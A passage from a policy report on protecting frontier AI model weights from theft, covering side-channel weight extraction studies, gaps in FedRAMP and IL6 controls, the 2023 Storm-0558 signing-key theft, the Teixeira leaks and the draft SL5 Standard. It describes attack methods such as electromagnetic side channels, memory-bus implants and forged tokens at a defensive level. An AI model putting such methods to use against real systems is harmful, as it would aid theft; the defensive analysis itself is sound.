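Horvath and colleagues also aimed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Statistical tests showed that the emissions varied with the weights, and the GPU's signal was still detectable 100 centimetres away through glass. Detecting that a weight affects a signal is much easier than working out its value, and they describe this part of their work as exploratory. They consider fine-tuned versions of public models a more practical target. If a developer has changed only a small subset of the weights, a thief can download the rest and only needs to recover that subset. This would not work on a frontier developer's unpublished model, because the thief could not download any of its weights.

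Qaiss and colleagues tested how the difficulty grows with model size. They simulated an attacker who could take measurements with no noise, which no real attacker can do.

| Network | Layers | Type of test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 2 | Real device | All 288 weights in the first layer | Horvath and colleagues |
| Small image network | 8 | Noise-free simulation | Equally accurate copy from 5,000 measurements | Qaiss and colleagues |
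| VGG-11 | 11 | Noise-free simulation | Equally accurate copy from 20,000 measurements | Qaiss and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | Noise-free simulation | Full recovery failed with 200,000 measurements | Qaiss and colleagues |

The same attack on AES, a standard cipher, needs fewer than ten noise-free measurements. Neural networks are harder to attack for two main reasons. The data vary less in deeper layers, which gives the attacker less to compare. Computers also round the results of arithmetic, so different guesses for a weight can produce the same number.

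Noise makes weights far harder to recover. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level from an earlier attack on a real GPU and applied it to a trained image network. Using more than 12 million simulated measurements, they recovered weights with 34 percent accuracy in the first layer and under 2 percent in the second.

These networks are much smaller than a frontier model. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 600 million times as many as Horvath and colleagues recovered. Depth may be the bigger obstacle, since Qaiss and colleagues found that the number of layers affected the difficulty much more than the number of weights did. For VGG-11, the measurements needed rose from 500 for the second layer to 20,000 for the whole network, an average increase of about 50% per layer. If that rate held for GPT-3's 96 layers, an attacker would need roughly 30 billion billion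 measurements, which would take more than 800 million years at a thousand a second. This extrapolation is crude, because language models have a different structure and someone may find a better method, but the attack would be impractical even if the estimate were far too high.

A thief may not need an exact copy, however. An approximate model that works equally well would be almost as valuable, and obtaining one takes far fewer measurements. Qaiss and colleagues also found that recovering only the early layers reduced the data needed to train a replacement for the rest.

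The architecture is easier to recover than the weights. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on a commercial Xilinx accelerator in which each type of layer produced a recognizable pattern in the power and emissions. Counting the layers was harder on hardware that runs many operations at once, as data centre GPUs do. Side-channel recovery of the architecture adds little to the danger of theft, because RAND already assumes that a thief can probably learn the architecture.

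Based on the published evidence, a company should worry more about side channels that expose keys than about an antenna that reads out a whole frontier model. That evidence may understate what states can do. The SL5 Standard assumes an attacker whose expertise is years ahead of public research.

### What the High baseline omits

Three controls in SP 800-53 are directly relevant to these leaks. PE-19 requires an organization to protect a system from information leakage through electromagnetic signals, and its enhancement PE-19(1) requires that protection to follow national policies on emissions security. SC-31 requires the organization to analyze covert channels and estimate how much data each could carry. None of the three is in the Low, Moderate or High baseline in SP 800-53B, and FedRAMP High doesn't add any of them.

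A covert channel, unlike a side channel, carries information that somebody sends deliberately. A malicious program on an isolated machine might vary the processor's workload so that a receiver outside the room could pick up a message in the emissions. Estimating a channel's capacity under SC-31 would be useful for weights, but a reviewer would have to apply the estimate to keys as well, because a channel too slow to matter for a terabyte file could still expose the key that decrypts it.

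Simply adding PE-19(1) to the baseline might not achieve much, because the control ties protection to the "security category or classification of the information", and a private company's weights are normally unclassified. A company could conclude that national policy requires nothing of it. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by naming the TEMPEST guidance that the company must follow.

Despite these omissions, the High baseline offers some protection against TEE.fail. The attack requires someone to open a server, and the baseline includes physical access control (PE-3), monitoring of physical access (PE-6), tamper protection (SR-9) and inspection (SR-10). These controls could stop an outsider or reveal the added device. They would be much less effective against a technician whose job includes opening servers, especially if the company inspects servers only when they arrive.

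The equipment is cheap enough for a disgruntled employee to buy, so a company aiming for RAND's SL3 should probably plan for memory-bus attacks. RAND places confidential computing at SL4. A company that adopts it earlier still needs two-person access to the machines or an equally strong physical safeguard.

### What 100 decibels of shielding means

The SL5 Standard requires much more than the simple TEMPEST protection that RAND includes at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues require radio-frequency shielding around Red Zones, which follow the government's rules for secure rooms, and dedicated power conditioning to stop attackers from reading secrets from the power lines. No wireless devices may operate inside. Systems that process protected models in the Weight Enclaves also need shielded racks that meet NSA specification 94-106.

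That specification's nominal attenuation is 100 decibels (dB) from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The signal that Horvath and colleagues picked up from the RTX 4090 is within this range, at about 2.6 gigahertz.

The decibel scale is logarithmic, and every 10 dB of attenuation cuts a signal's power to a tenth.

| Attenuation | Share of the power that gets through | Equivalent distance for a signal measured at 1 metre |
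|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1 in 100 | 10 metres |
| 40 dB | 1 in 10,000 | 100 metres |
| 60 dB | 1 in a million | 1 kilometre |
| 100 dB | 1 in 10 billion | 100 kilometres |

The last column assumes that the signal spreads through open air. An antenna one metre from a rack with 100 dB of shielding would then receive as weak a signal as an antenna 100 kilometres from an unshielded rack. Real installations can fall short of the nominal figure because power, cooling and data lines must pass through the shield. The draft requires that these openings not compromise the integrity of the room's perimeter.

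Shielding also has no effect on a device that somebody has already placed inside the rack, so it would not stop TEE.fail. At SL5, the main value of shielding is closing a route that remains after the company has disconnected the network from the outside world.

### How much protection is enough

RAND's experts disagreed widely about side channels. RAND's feasibility scores are rounded averages, so a middling score could include ratings from some experts who thought an attack nearly impossible and others who thought it practical. Six of the 32 experts were government specialists in information security for national security, and they were the group most likely to know about classified work on emissions.

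Newer public research gives some support both to sceptics and to those who take the threat seriously. Nobody has published an attack that comes close to extracting a frontier model from a GPU's emissions, but TEE.fail cut the cost of one kind of attack by more than 99 percent and recovered keys from current servers.

The right amount of shielding is also unsettled, and Thiergart and colleagues list physical security among the areas where their draft has open questions. At a guarded perimeter 100 metres from the machines, a signal is about 40 dB weaker than at one metre, even without shielding. But that distance doesn't protect against a receiver that an insider or a visitor carries into the building, which is a reason to shield the racks as well as the room.

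The strongest results so far come from a small robotics computer and a consumer graphics card, so better measurements of data centre accelerators would help to settle the question. A company planning a new building can't easily wait for those measurements, because shielding is much cheaper to include in the design than to add to a finished room. It would be sensible to shield the rooms from the start and choose the racks after testing how much the company's own accelerators emit.

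## State operations: the 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key

An attacker who holds a signing key can forge credentials that a computer accepts as genuine. TEE.fail demonstrated this on test machines. In 2023 a group linked to the Chinese government remotely used forged credentials against the US government and kept access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The most detailed public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts that studied major cyber incidents.

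The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon, and R. Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several of the victims at the department were preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing.

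The hackers took email, but a company that keeps model weights in a cloud also relies on an identity system to control who can read them. A similar key theft could therefore expose the weights.

### What the key allowed

When someone signs in to a Microsoft account, the identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, that names the user and is signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens that user's mailbox. Storm-0558 had a copy of a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could forge tokens in any user's name. Strong passwords and multifactor authentication did not help, because the mail service accepted a forged token as proof that the user had already passed those checks.

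The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. But at customers' request, Microsoft had published its consumer and enterprise keys in one list, and it had not properly updated the software that checks tokens to tell the keys apart. The mail service therefore accepted a consumer key for government mailboxes. With the key and this flaw, the attackers could open essentially any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

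Microsoft had also meant to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them entirely that year after the process was linked to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

### How the State Department noticed

On 15 June 2023, a month after the first known access, the State Department's security staff spotted anomalies in its email system. The next day, their custom rule "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts about unusual access to mailboxes. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft. Ten days later, Microsoft discovered that someone was forging tokens with its key.

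The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department did not have that licence and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week after State discovered it. Microsoft then turned on the better logging, but it had never collected records of the earlier activity.

### What Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key. They ranged from an insider copying the key when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer breaking the cryptography. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the most probable source was a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. Microsoft soon realized it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024.

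Storm-0558 had access to Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. The group had compromised the device of an engineer at a company that Microsoft then bought, and Microsoft gave the engineer access to its network without detecting the compromise. Microsoft believes that this intrusion was probably connected to the theft of the key, but it has no direct evidence, and it lacked the logs to establish when the key was stolen. The Board considered an unexplained theft worse than one by known means, because Microsoft could not be sure that it had closed the route the group used. Microsoft also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

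### Which authorization the service held

According to ProPublica, the hackers got into the Government Community Cloud (GCC), the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud. FedRAMP's marketplace entry, *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services*, lists GCC's certification as Class C (Moderate), dating from 20 November 2014. A Class D (High) version, listed separately, is still in process and has no agency authorizations.

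The official listing gives the impact level of Microsoft's GCC service as Moderate. *Office 365 GCC*, a Microsoft service description, claims accreditation at the High level, but the listing is better evidence, and another Microsoft page also gives the level as Moderate. That page adds that GCC runs on the same shared service as Microsoft's commercial plans.

The breach is therefore direct evidence only about a Moderate service, but FedRAMP's High baseline might not have helped much. Its main addition on key management, SC-12(1), requires keeping information available when users lose their keys, which does not protect against a thief who has copied one.

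### Missing, badly implemented or untested

Several things went wrong, and the baseline is to blame for only some of them. The matches and verdicts below are judgements.

| What went wrong | Nearest control | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A key from 2016 still worked in 2023 | SC-12, key management | Open parameter; poor implementation |
| Government mailboxes accepted a consumer key | AC-3, access enforcement | Poor implementation that testing did not catch |
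| Microsoft accepted tokens that it had not issued | IA-13, identity providers | Missing control at the time |
| Most victims lacked the log that revealed the attack | AU-2, event logging | Open parameter |

NIST added the control IA-13, which covers protecting signing keys and verifying tokens, to the catalogue in November 2023, a few months after the breach. NIST has not changed its baseline selections, so no baseline includes IA-13.

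In a letter asking three agencies to hold Microsoft responsible, Senator Ron Wyden (2023) argued that federal guidelines already called for companies to replace keys like the old Microsoft key more often. The Board, however, found that the government's compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". Both can be right, because SC-12 requires an organization to manage its keys but lets it define the requirements. A company can therefore ignore good advice about replacing keys and still have a document that satisfies the control.

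The stolen key belonged to Microsoft's consumer service, which may have been outside the boundary of the government authorization. If so, the government's email depended on a system that no federal assessor had examined, even if every control inside the boundary was in place. An AI developer could have the same problem if its authorized service trusted keys from an older product.

Other cloud companies had stronger defences. Google records many of the credentials it issues, so it can reject one it has no record of issuing. Amazon derives narrow signing keys for its customers, and each signature authorizes only one action. According to the Board, each practice it recommended was already used by at least one major provider and would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. Google and Amazon also sell federally authorized services, so the baseline evidently allowed good key management,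 but agencies could not tell from an authorization which providers practised it.

The breach shows that a provider could hold the authorization for almost nine years with a serious weakness in the system that authenticated its users. A single breach cannot show how often the Moderate baseline fails, because nobody publishes a list of the attacks the baseline has stopped.

### What the Board asked of FedRAMP

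The Board directed five of its 25 recommendations at FedRAMP and the baselines:

- FedRAMP should periodically re-examine old authorizations, with priority for widely used services. The marketplace now credits GCC with 97 authorizations.
- It should set up a technical advisory group.
- It should be able to call in government experts for a special review of a service in an especially serious case.
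- It should set a stronger minimum for logging under AU-2 and require providers to give customers the logs at no extra cost.
- NIST should keep adding and removing baseline controls as threats change, with advice from FedRAMP.

A separate recommendation was for NIST to improve the catalogue's coverage of cloud identity systems. The AU-2 proposal would have set a common value for an open parameter. FedRAMP did the opposite in June 2026, when it withdrew most of its parameter values.

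### What a FedRAMP assessment tests

In an assessment on the Rev5 route, an independent assessor compares the provider's security plan with the list of controls, interviews staff, scans for known vulnerabilities and carries out a penetration test. The testers usually start from set positions, such as the open internet or an ordinary customer's account, and try to reach other customers' data or the provider's management systems. An agency and FedRAMP then review the results. Under continuous monitoring, the provider usually scans every month and reports any unfixed weaknesses. An assessor retests some of the controls each year.

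Wyden asked why the external audits required for FedRAMP had not exposed Microsoft's practices. The Board faulted the requirements but did not explain what the auditors had checked. Each part of an assessment could plausibly have missed the flaws. A security plan can describe how a company replaces keys without revealing that it has stopped replacing them. Scanners look for catalogued vulnerabilities, and cloud providers do not always disclose flaws that they can fix without their customers' help. A penetration tester without the signing key could not have forged a token to see whether the mail service would accept it.

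Even the document review can fail, as ProPublica found when it investigated FedRAMP's handling of GCC High, Microsoft's suite for more sensitive government data. In 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. The reviewers started with Exchange Online and never got past it. FedRAMP ended the talks in October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions.

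A new team took over in 2024. It reviewed only two of the suite's many services and found fundamental problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing weaknesses on time. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it, and attached a report warning agencies of unknown risks.

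Microsoft confirmed the long dispute but blamed it partly on the lack of a standard for the diagrams. It told ProPublica it had supplied comprehensive documentation and had never received the team's final criticism. In its account of the authorization, Microsoft calls repeated exchanges like these a normal part of a rigorous High assessment. A former FedRAMP reviewer said two firms Microsoft had hired as assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. Kratos said it would never approve a product it could not fully vet. The harshest judgements come from internal documents and unnamed reviewers, but nobody disputes that the review took more than four years.

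RAND's SL3 benchmark would instead test a system with an elite, well-funded red team that can study the design and code. Such a team could have found the consumer-key flaw by reading the software that checked tokens, and it might also have noticed a seven-year-old key. It might still have failed, because it would have had to choose where to look in an enormous body of code. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, so it could hardly pay for such teams, and the providers would have to.

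### Where Storm-0558 belongs on the attacker scale

Storm-0558 fits OC4 best. According to Google, at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 is linked to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft of authentication secrets from the security company RSA. Investigators of the earlier attacks judged the Aurora group to be well resourced and deeply knowledgeable about authentication. In 2023 Storm-0558 went after many victims at once, using servers that Microsoft considered less sophisticated than Storm-0558's earlier networks. The 2023 campaign looks more like the regular work of a leading state group than a top-priority operation against one target.

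The placement is uncertain because it is not publicly known how the group got the key. Stealing it through an engineer's compromised account would be well within OC4's abilities, but placing an insider in the room where Microsoft created it would suggest a much larger effort.

The operation used two attack vectors on RAND's list: access to secret material that undermines a protocol, and vulnerabilities in the access control system. A company aiming for SL4 should therefore plan for an attacker with a valid signing key. A hardware limit on output would still slow the attacker, because a forged token cannot change the limit. Two-person approval might fail completely if the approval system trusted the stolen key, because the attacker could forge both people's consent.

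### What an OC5 operation adds

RAND defines OC5 as operations comparable to the work of up to about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. These people include specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, and they may spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation. The state gives them legal cover and access to the communications it intercepts. For comparison, RAND cites an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's investment in cyber operations, and a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. Even the richest states could run only a few OC5 operations at a time.

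The eight attack vectors that are feasible only for OC4 or OC5 actors probably include direct access to zero-days at scale, digital access to air-gapped networks, and military takeover, judging by the resources these require.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has found or fixed. A capable criminal group may find one and use it until the vendor releases a patch, but a state with a large stock of zero-days can then switch to another. Faster patching does little against such a state, and the scans in a FedRAMP assessment cannot find zero-days because they search for known flaws. The experts disagreed sharply about how feasible it is to have access to so many zero-days.

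An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, but an attacker can still reach it through equipment or files that people carry in, as the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme showed. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The cable is cheap, but getting it to the right machine inside a guarded building may take a state's resources.

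People usually estimate security by what an attack would cost, but RAND warns that this is misleading when the attacker is a state. If a method of breaking into a browser costs $500,000 to develop, a criminal who wants to steal one model has to pay the whole amount, while an intelligence service that developed the method for earlier targets can reuse it for very little.

### Whether any list of controls can show resistance

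Some critics object in principle to using lists of controls against such attackers. A list covers the methods that its writers know about, and RAND assumes that capable states have others, so a system could meet every item and still fall to an unlisted attack. Tests cannot show that a system would withstand these attackers either, because no company can hire a red team with $1 billion and years to spend, and a larger team might get in where a smaller one failed.

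Formal standards also tend to treat security as enforcing a policy, even though the policy may be wrong. Microsoft's mail service followed its rule, which was to accept tokens signed with a key on the common list. An assessor who checked only whether the service followed that rule would have found no problem.

The most sceptical critics doubt that even the SL5 measures would protect a file in daily use from an OC5 operation for two years. They also expect companies to reject the hardest requirements, such as full isolation and control of the supply chain, and adopt weaker measures that they call equivalent. Some of RAND's own experts were just as pessimistic.

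Much of this is persuasive as an argument against certificates, but the controls may still be useful because a defence can make theft less likely without making it impossible. A state can try more than once. If each of ten independent attempts had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 40 percent. If better defences cut the chance per attempt to 1 percent, the total would fall to about 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but with those lower odds, a state that can mount few such operations might well choose a different target.

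Storm-0558's behaviour also suggests that detection matters to states. The group could have opened almost any mailbox, but Microsoft believes it limited its targets to reduce the risk of discovery. When Microsoft cancelled the key, the group almost immediately switched to phishing, a much weaker method. Discovery had destroyed a capability that the group could otherwise have kept using, a setback that one more barrier may not impose on a state.

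Detection helps less with weights than with email. Discovering the intrusion let the State Department protect messages its staff had yet to write, but a company cannot take back a stolen copy of a model. State took a month to detect the intrusion. In that time, a thief could remove a terabyte at about 3 megabits a second, which is slower than many home internet connections. A company would have to detect the theft within hours or days, or limit outbound data so tightly that a thief could not copy the weights in a month.

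A company can test this without imitating a billion-dollar operation. It could give a red team a valid signing key without telling the staff on duty, then measure how much data the team removes before anyone notices. The result would not prove resistance to OC5, but it would show more about how safe the weights are than a document stating that the company manages its keys.

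## Classified systems: what Impact Level 6 adds

Storm-0558 could use forged tokens against Microsoft's mail service from anywhere because the service was on the internet. Under Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret, users connect over SIPRNet, the department's separate network for Secret information, or over another approved private circuit. A forged token for an IL6 service would therefore be of little use to a hacker who had only an internet connection.

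IL6 also fixes many of the High baseline's weaknesses in staff screening and building security. It does much less about the chips that run a model or the researchers who work with its weights every day.

### Four layers of requirements

DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) assembles IL6 from four layers.

| Layer | Who wrote it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
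| FedRAMP High | FedRAMP | The strictest list of controls for unclassified cloud services |
| FedRAMP+ | Defense Department | Extra controls and set values for many parameters |
| CNSSI 1253 | Committee on National Security Systems | Baselines for national security systems, including controls specific to them |
| Classified Information Overlay | The same committee | Additions and changes for systems that hold classified information |

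CNSSI 1253 rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately instead of merging them into one grade. An IL6 service must meet the high baseline for confidentiality and integrity, while each customer negotiates availability in its contract. Unlike a FedRAMP High label, an IL6 label therefore shows that keeping the data secret is important.

FedRAMP+ adds several controls that the baselines don't select, including PS-3(4), on citizenship, and SC-12(6), on physical control of encryption keys. At IL6 only, it also adds MA-5(2) to MA-5(4), three enhancements on the clearances and nationality of people who maintain classified systems. Microsoft's use of engineers in China would have been hard to reconcile with those three enhancements.

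When the layers give different values for the same parameter, DISA's guide gives precedence to the classified overlay, including over FedRAMP+. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a web tool that takes IL6 as its starting point, puts FedRAMP+ above the overlay. This could change a provider's settings. For example, FedRAMP+ locks an account that uses a SIPRNet token after five failed sign-in attempts. If the overlay set the limit at three, a provider following DISA would use three and one following the catalogue would use five. DISA grants the authorizations, so its order should prevail.

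DISA revises these rules often. The order above comes from Release 2, of January 2025, but Knox Systems, which sells compliance services, gives the current release as Release 6, of December 2025, in its *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026). A provider should check the newer release before relying on that order. The basic layers seem stable, since Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes much the same ones under an older edition of the guide.

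The department also sets its own values for many, though perhaps not all, of the parameters that FedRAMP left open in June 2026. For a few controls, including PS-4, which covers removing departing staff's access, the January 2025 guide lets providers use FedRAMP's value. Some of these controls may now have no value unless the overlay or a later release supplies one.

### Staff, networks and shared machines

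At IL6, the government, rather than the cloud company, decides how thoroughly the company's engineers must be screened. All staff with access to the system must be US citizens and pass at least a Tier 3 investigation, the kind required for a Secret clearance. People whose mistakes or misconduct could affect the whole government need a Tier 5 investigation, the kind required for Top Secret. Cleaners need a Tier 3 investigation or an escort. The company's top managers must also hold clearances or show that they can get them.

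The equipment must also be separate. DISA describes an IL6 service as a closed, self-contained environment on infrastructure the provider uses for nothing else. Administrators sign in with hardware tokens tied to a certificate system that DISA operates, so someone who stole a key from a provider's consumer service could not use it to create a valid credential. STIG Viewer's *V-259887* (2025) reproduces an August 2025 rule for the department's own cloud customers. The rule also requires dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work, and it rates any violation as high severity.

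This separation has two weaknesses. IL6 excludes commercial customers but allows federal agencies to share machines, separated only by software, so a standard IL6 service could fail SL3's requirement for unshared machines. DISA also expects the classified service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one. A state could find a flaw in the commercial version and keep it to use once it gains access to the classified network.

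An AI developer can't simply buy IL6 protection for its research, because only providers under contract to a federal department may offer an IL6 service, and its customers are agencies and contractors doing classified work. If the Defense Department runs a developer's model at IL6, the copies on the developer's own cluster are no safer.

### Secure rooms and ICD 705

On a military site, an IL6 system belongs in a "secure room" approved for open storage, where classified material can be left outside a safe after staff go home. A commercial provider's own building needs a facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors that handle classified information.

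Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705 governs SCIFs, the rooms where people read, discuss and process a more sensitive category of intelligence called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). Its specifications cover intrusion alarms, access control, soundproofing, protection against electronic emissions that could leak information, and the construction of walls, floors and ceilings. A government official reviews the plans and accredits the finished room. Builders also need a security plan for the construction, because a listening device is easiest to hide before the walls are closed.

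IL6 does not require a SCIF because it covers information only up to Secret. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to a SCIF, so a company aiming for SL5 would need more secure rooms than an IL6 data centre has. Thiergart and colleagues adapt ICD 705 for private companies by letting the company's chief security officer or site security manager act as the accrediting authority. This is practical, but it removes the outside inspector. A security chief may find it hard to reject a nearly finished building when each week of delay loses the company money.

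Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that ICD 705 may need an update for AI data centres. Most SCIFs are offices or small computer rooms. A building full of accelerators needs far more power and cooling, and therefore more openings in its perimeter.

### FIPS 140-3 Level 3 and Type 1 encryptors

Data that travels between two secure buildings needs encryption. Classified information requires NSA-approved cryptography, traditionally a Type 1 device, which NSA has certified for the purpose. Commercial encryptors instead carry certificates under FIPS 140-3, which has four levels. At Level 3, a device must identify each operator individually and respond to physical tampering, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the case.

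| | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | NSA Type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates it | An accredited laboratory; NIST and its Canadian partner review the results | NSA |
| What it is meant to protect | Sensitive unclassified information | Classified information, up to the level NSA approves |
| Who can obtain it | Any commercial buyer, subject to export rules | Government users and sponsored contractors |
| Who controls handling | The owner | The owner, under government rules for tracking devices and keys |

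A Level 3 certificate covers only the cryptographic module. The rest of the encryptor, such as the software that administrators use to configure it, may contain flaws that the laboratory never looked for. NSA examines a Type 1 device much more broadly, including its emissions, but a private developer can't get one without a government sponsor.

For some classified uses, NSA accepts two independent layers of approved commercial encryption as an alternative. Thiergart and colleagues borrow this "Rule of Two" and call for two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers, each with at least a Level 3 certificate. Suppose each encryptor has a 10 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both encryptors fail is 1 percent. If both suppliers use the same chip or software library, that chance could be close to 10 percent. Thiergart and colleagues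 leave open whether several encryptors in a row could protect a long-distance link from a state.

IL6 also gives the customer control of the encryption keys for its stored data, from their creation to their destruction, which makes it harder for the cloud provider's staff to read that data. If the provider wants to manage keys for the customer, NSA evaluates the provider's key service over at least three months, preferably by testing it directly. This evaluation is much more thorough than the review of key management that Microsoft's mail service seems to have received before 2023.

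### IL6 against four kinds of attack

The verdicts in this table are judgements based on the attacks described in earlier sections.

| Attack | What IL6 adds to High | What it leaves open | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Government investigations, US citizenship, an insider threat programme | Misuse by someone with a clearance | Much better, but short of SL3 |
| Altered hardware | No internet route for an implant's signals | Changes made in the factory | Limits the damage more than it detects the cause |
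| Side channels | Guarded rooms; national TEMPEST policy applies | A cleared technician who opens a server | Good against outsiders |
| OC5 operations | Fewer routes in; staff who are harder to recruit | Planted staff, carried-in devices, unknown flaws | Not enough |

A company that stores weights on a standard IL6 service would probably fall somewhat below SL3, because IL6 lacks SL3's restrictions on how people can use the weights. If the company added copy-resistant interfaces, two-person approval, its own machines and an elite red team, it would probably reach SL3 and meet several parts of SL4, such as separate premises. It would still lack SL4's confidential computing and hardware limits on output.

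The government's classification system also suggests that IL6 is too low for SL5. Officials mark information Secret when its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret when the damage could be exceptionally grave. A model that a foreign state would spend $1 billion to steal seems to fit the Top Secret definition better.

### The Teixeira leaks

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had passed the kind of vetting that private AI companies can't carry out. He maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod and held a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI. From 2022 he shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, on the chat service Discord, first by typing out what he had read and later by posting photographs of printed documents he had taken home. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded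 guilty the following March, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

The room and the network were both approved for information more sensitive than IL6 allows. Their protections were mostly meant to keep outsiders out, but Teixeira was authorized to be there. His technical job gave him access to a network full of intelligence reports that he had no need to read.

The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that people in the unit had seen him taking notes on classified material, and that supervisors had told him to stop looking at intelligence unrelated to his work. Some who knew about his behaviour deliberately did not report all of it to security officials. The inspector general also found that members of the small night shift could be alone for hours and that the unit had no controls to monitor printing. AC-6 and PM-12 address the excessive access and the unreported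 warnings, so this was mainly a failure to carry out the controls rather than a gap in them.

Weights would be harder to steal this way. One terabyte printed in hexadecimal, at 5,000 characters a page, would fill about 400 million pages, but a 256-bit key is only 64 characters and would fit on a sticky note. A thief who already had the encrypted weights, or expected an accomplice to get them, would need only the key. A limit on outgoing data would not stop someone from memorizing a key or writing it down, which is a good reason to keep keys in hardware that never displays them.

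### What IL6 was not designed for

DISA wrote its guide for cloud services that store files, run ordinary applications and serve many separate customers. Frontier AI differs from these services in at least three ways.

**Weights in use.** Under IL6, providers must encrypt stored data and are told not to leave an unencrypted key in memory longer than necessary. But an accelerator holds readable weights for as long as it runs the model, which could be weeks on a busy service. Putting an accelerator without tamper protection in a guarded room reduces the number of people who can reach it, but anyone with access and the right skills could still attack it.

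A large model may run across thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data, so a lot of sensitive traffic stays inside the perimeter, where a network encryptor at the edge doesn't protect it. Replacing faulty hardware adds another risk. If 1 percent of 20,000 accelerators needed replacing each month, technicians would make about 200 replacements, and each would be a chance to add a device or remove a component. IL6 has strict rules for discarded storage (a provider can't reuse it at a lower classification), but a data centre would also need a procedure for returning faulty accelerators to the manufacturer, or a policy of never returning them.

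Under the clearance system, a person may read a document once an agency has established that they are trustworthy and need to know its contents. This system suits model weights poorly, because hundreds of researchers may have a legitimate need to train, adjust or examine the model, and any of them could copy the weights. IL6 would also exclude every researcher who isn't a US citizen, so a developer that moved its research to an IL6 system would immediately lose part of its staff.

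## The SL5 Standard: extending SP 800-53 to the strongest attackers

DISA wrote the IL6 rules for ordinary cloud services. The SL5 Standard also draws on the SP 800-53 controls, but it is designed around an AI developer's own network and the strongest attackers on RAND's scale. It is the most direct published link between SP 800-53 and RAND's levels, although it covers only SL5 and is still a preliminary draft.

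### Who wrote it and why they chose SP 800-53

The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project within a non-profit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Lisa Thiergart leads the project with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. They want American AI companies to be able to turn on SL5 protection within three to six months of deciding they need it. The group started in March 2025 and had about 40 members that May, when Thiergart (2025) described its plans in *Security*, a conference talk. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) report in *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* that the group's technical side now has 100 people, including engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data centre operators.

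The Task Force released version 0.1 in March 2026, posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May, and updated the web edition on 4 June. The web edition is still version 0.1, and no later version is known.

Thiergart and colleagues credit contributors from industry and government, including Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole draft. Staff of companies that might one day have to meet the standard helped shape it, which makes the requirements more likely to work in practice but is also a reason to want an independent review. There is no known independent review yet.

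The draft is an overlay, a set of additions and changes that adapts SP 800-53 to one kind of system. Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for using one. High-security organizations have long used the catalogue. A company that has implemented the catalogue's controls can adopt an overlay more easily than a new framework. An overlay also shows only what is new or different for SL5, so readers don't have to search for it among familiar requirements.

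These are reasons to use the catalogue, but they don't imply that the existing baselines are strong enough. In SP 800-53B, NIST lists conditions that the baselines do not address, including insider threats and advanced persistent threats within the organization. NIST expects organizations facing either threat to need additional controls. A company that holds valuable weights faces both, so by NIST's account even the High baseline is probably insufficient for it.

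NIST also assumed that its baselines would apply to general-purpose systems. An isolated network that runs only approved AI software fits that assumption poorly, so some baseline requirements don't make sense there. SC-7, for example, requires a separate subnetwork for parts of the system that the public can reach. The draft marks this requirement as not applicable because the SL5 network has no such parts.

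### What the draft leaves out

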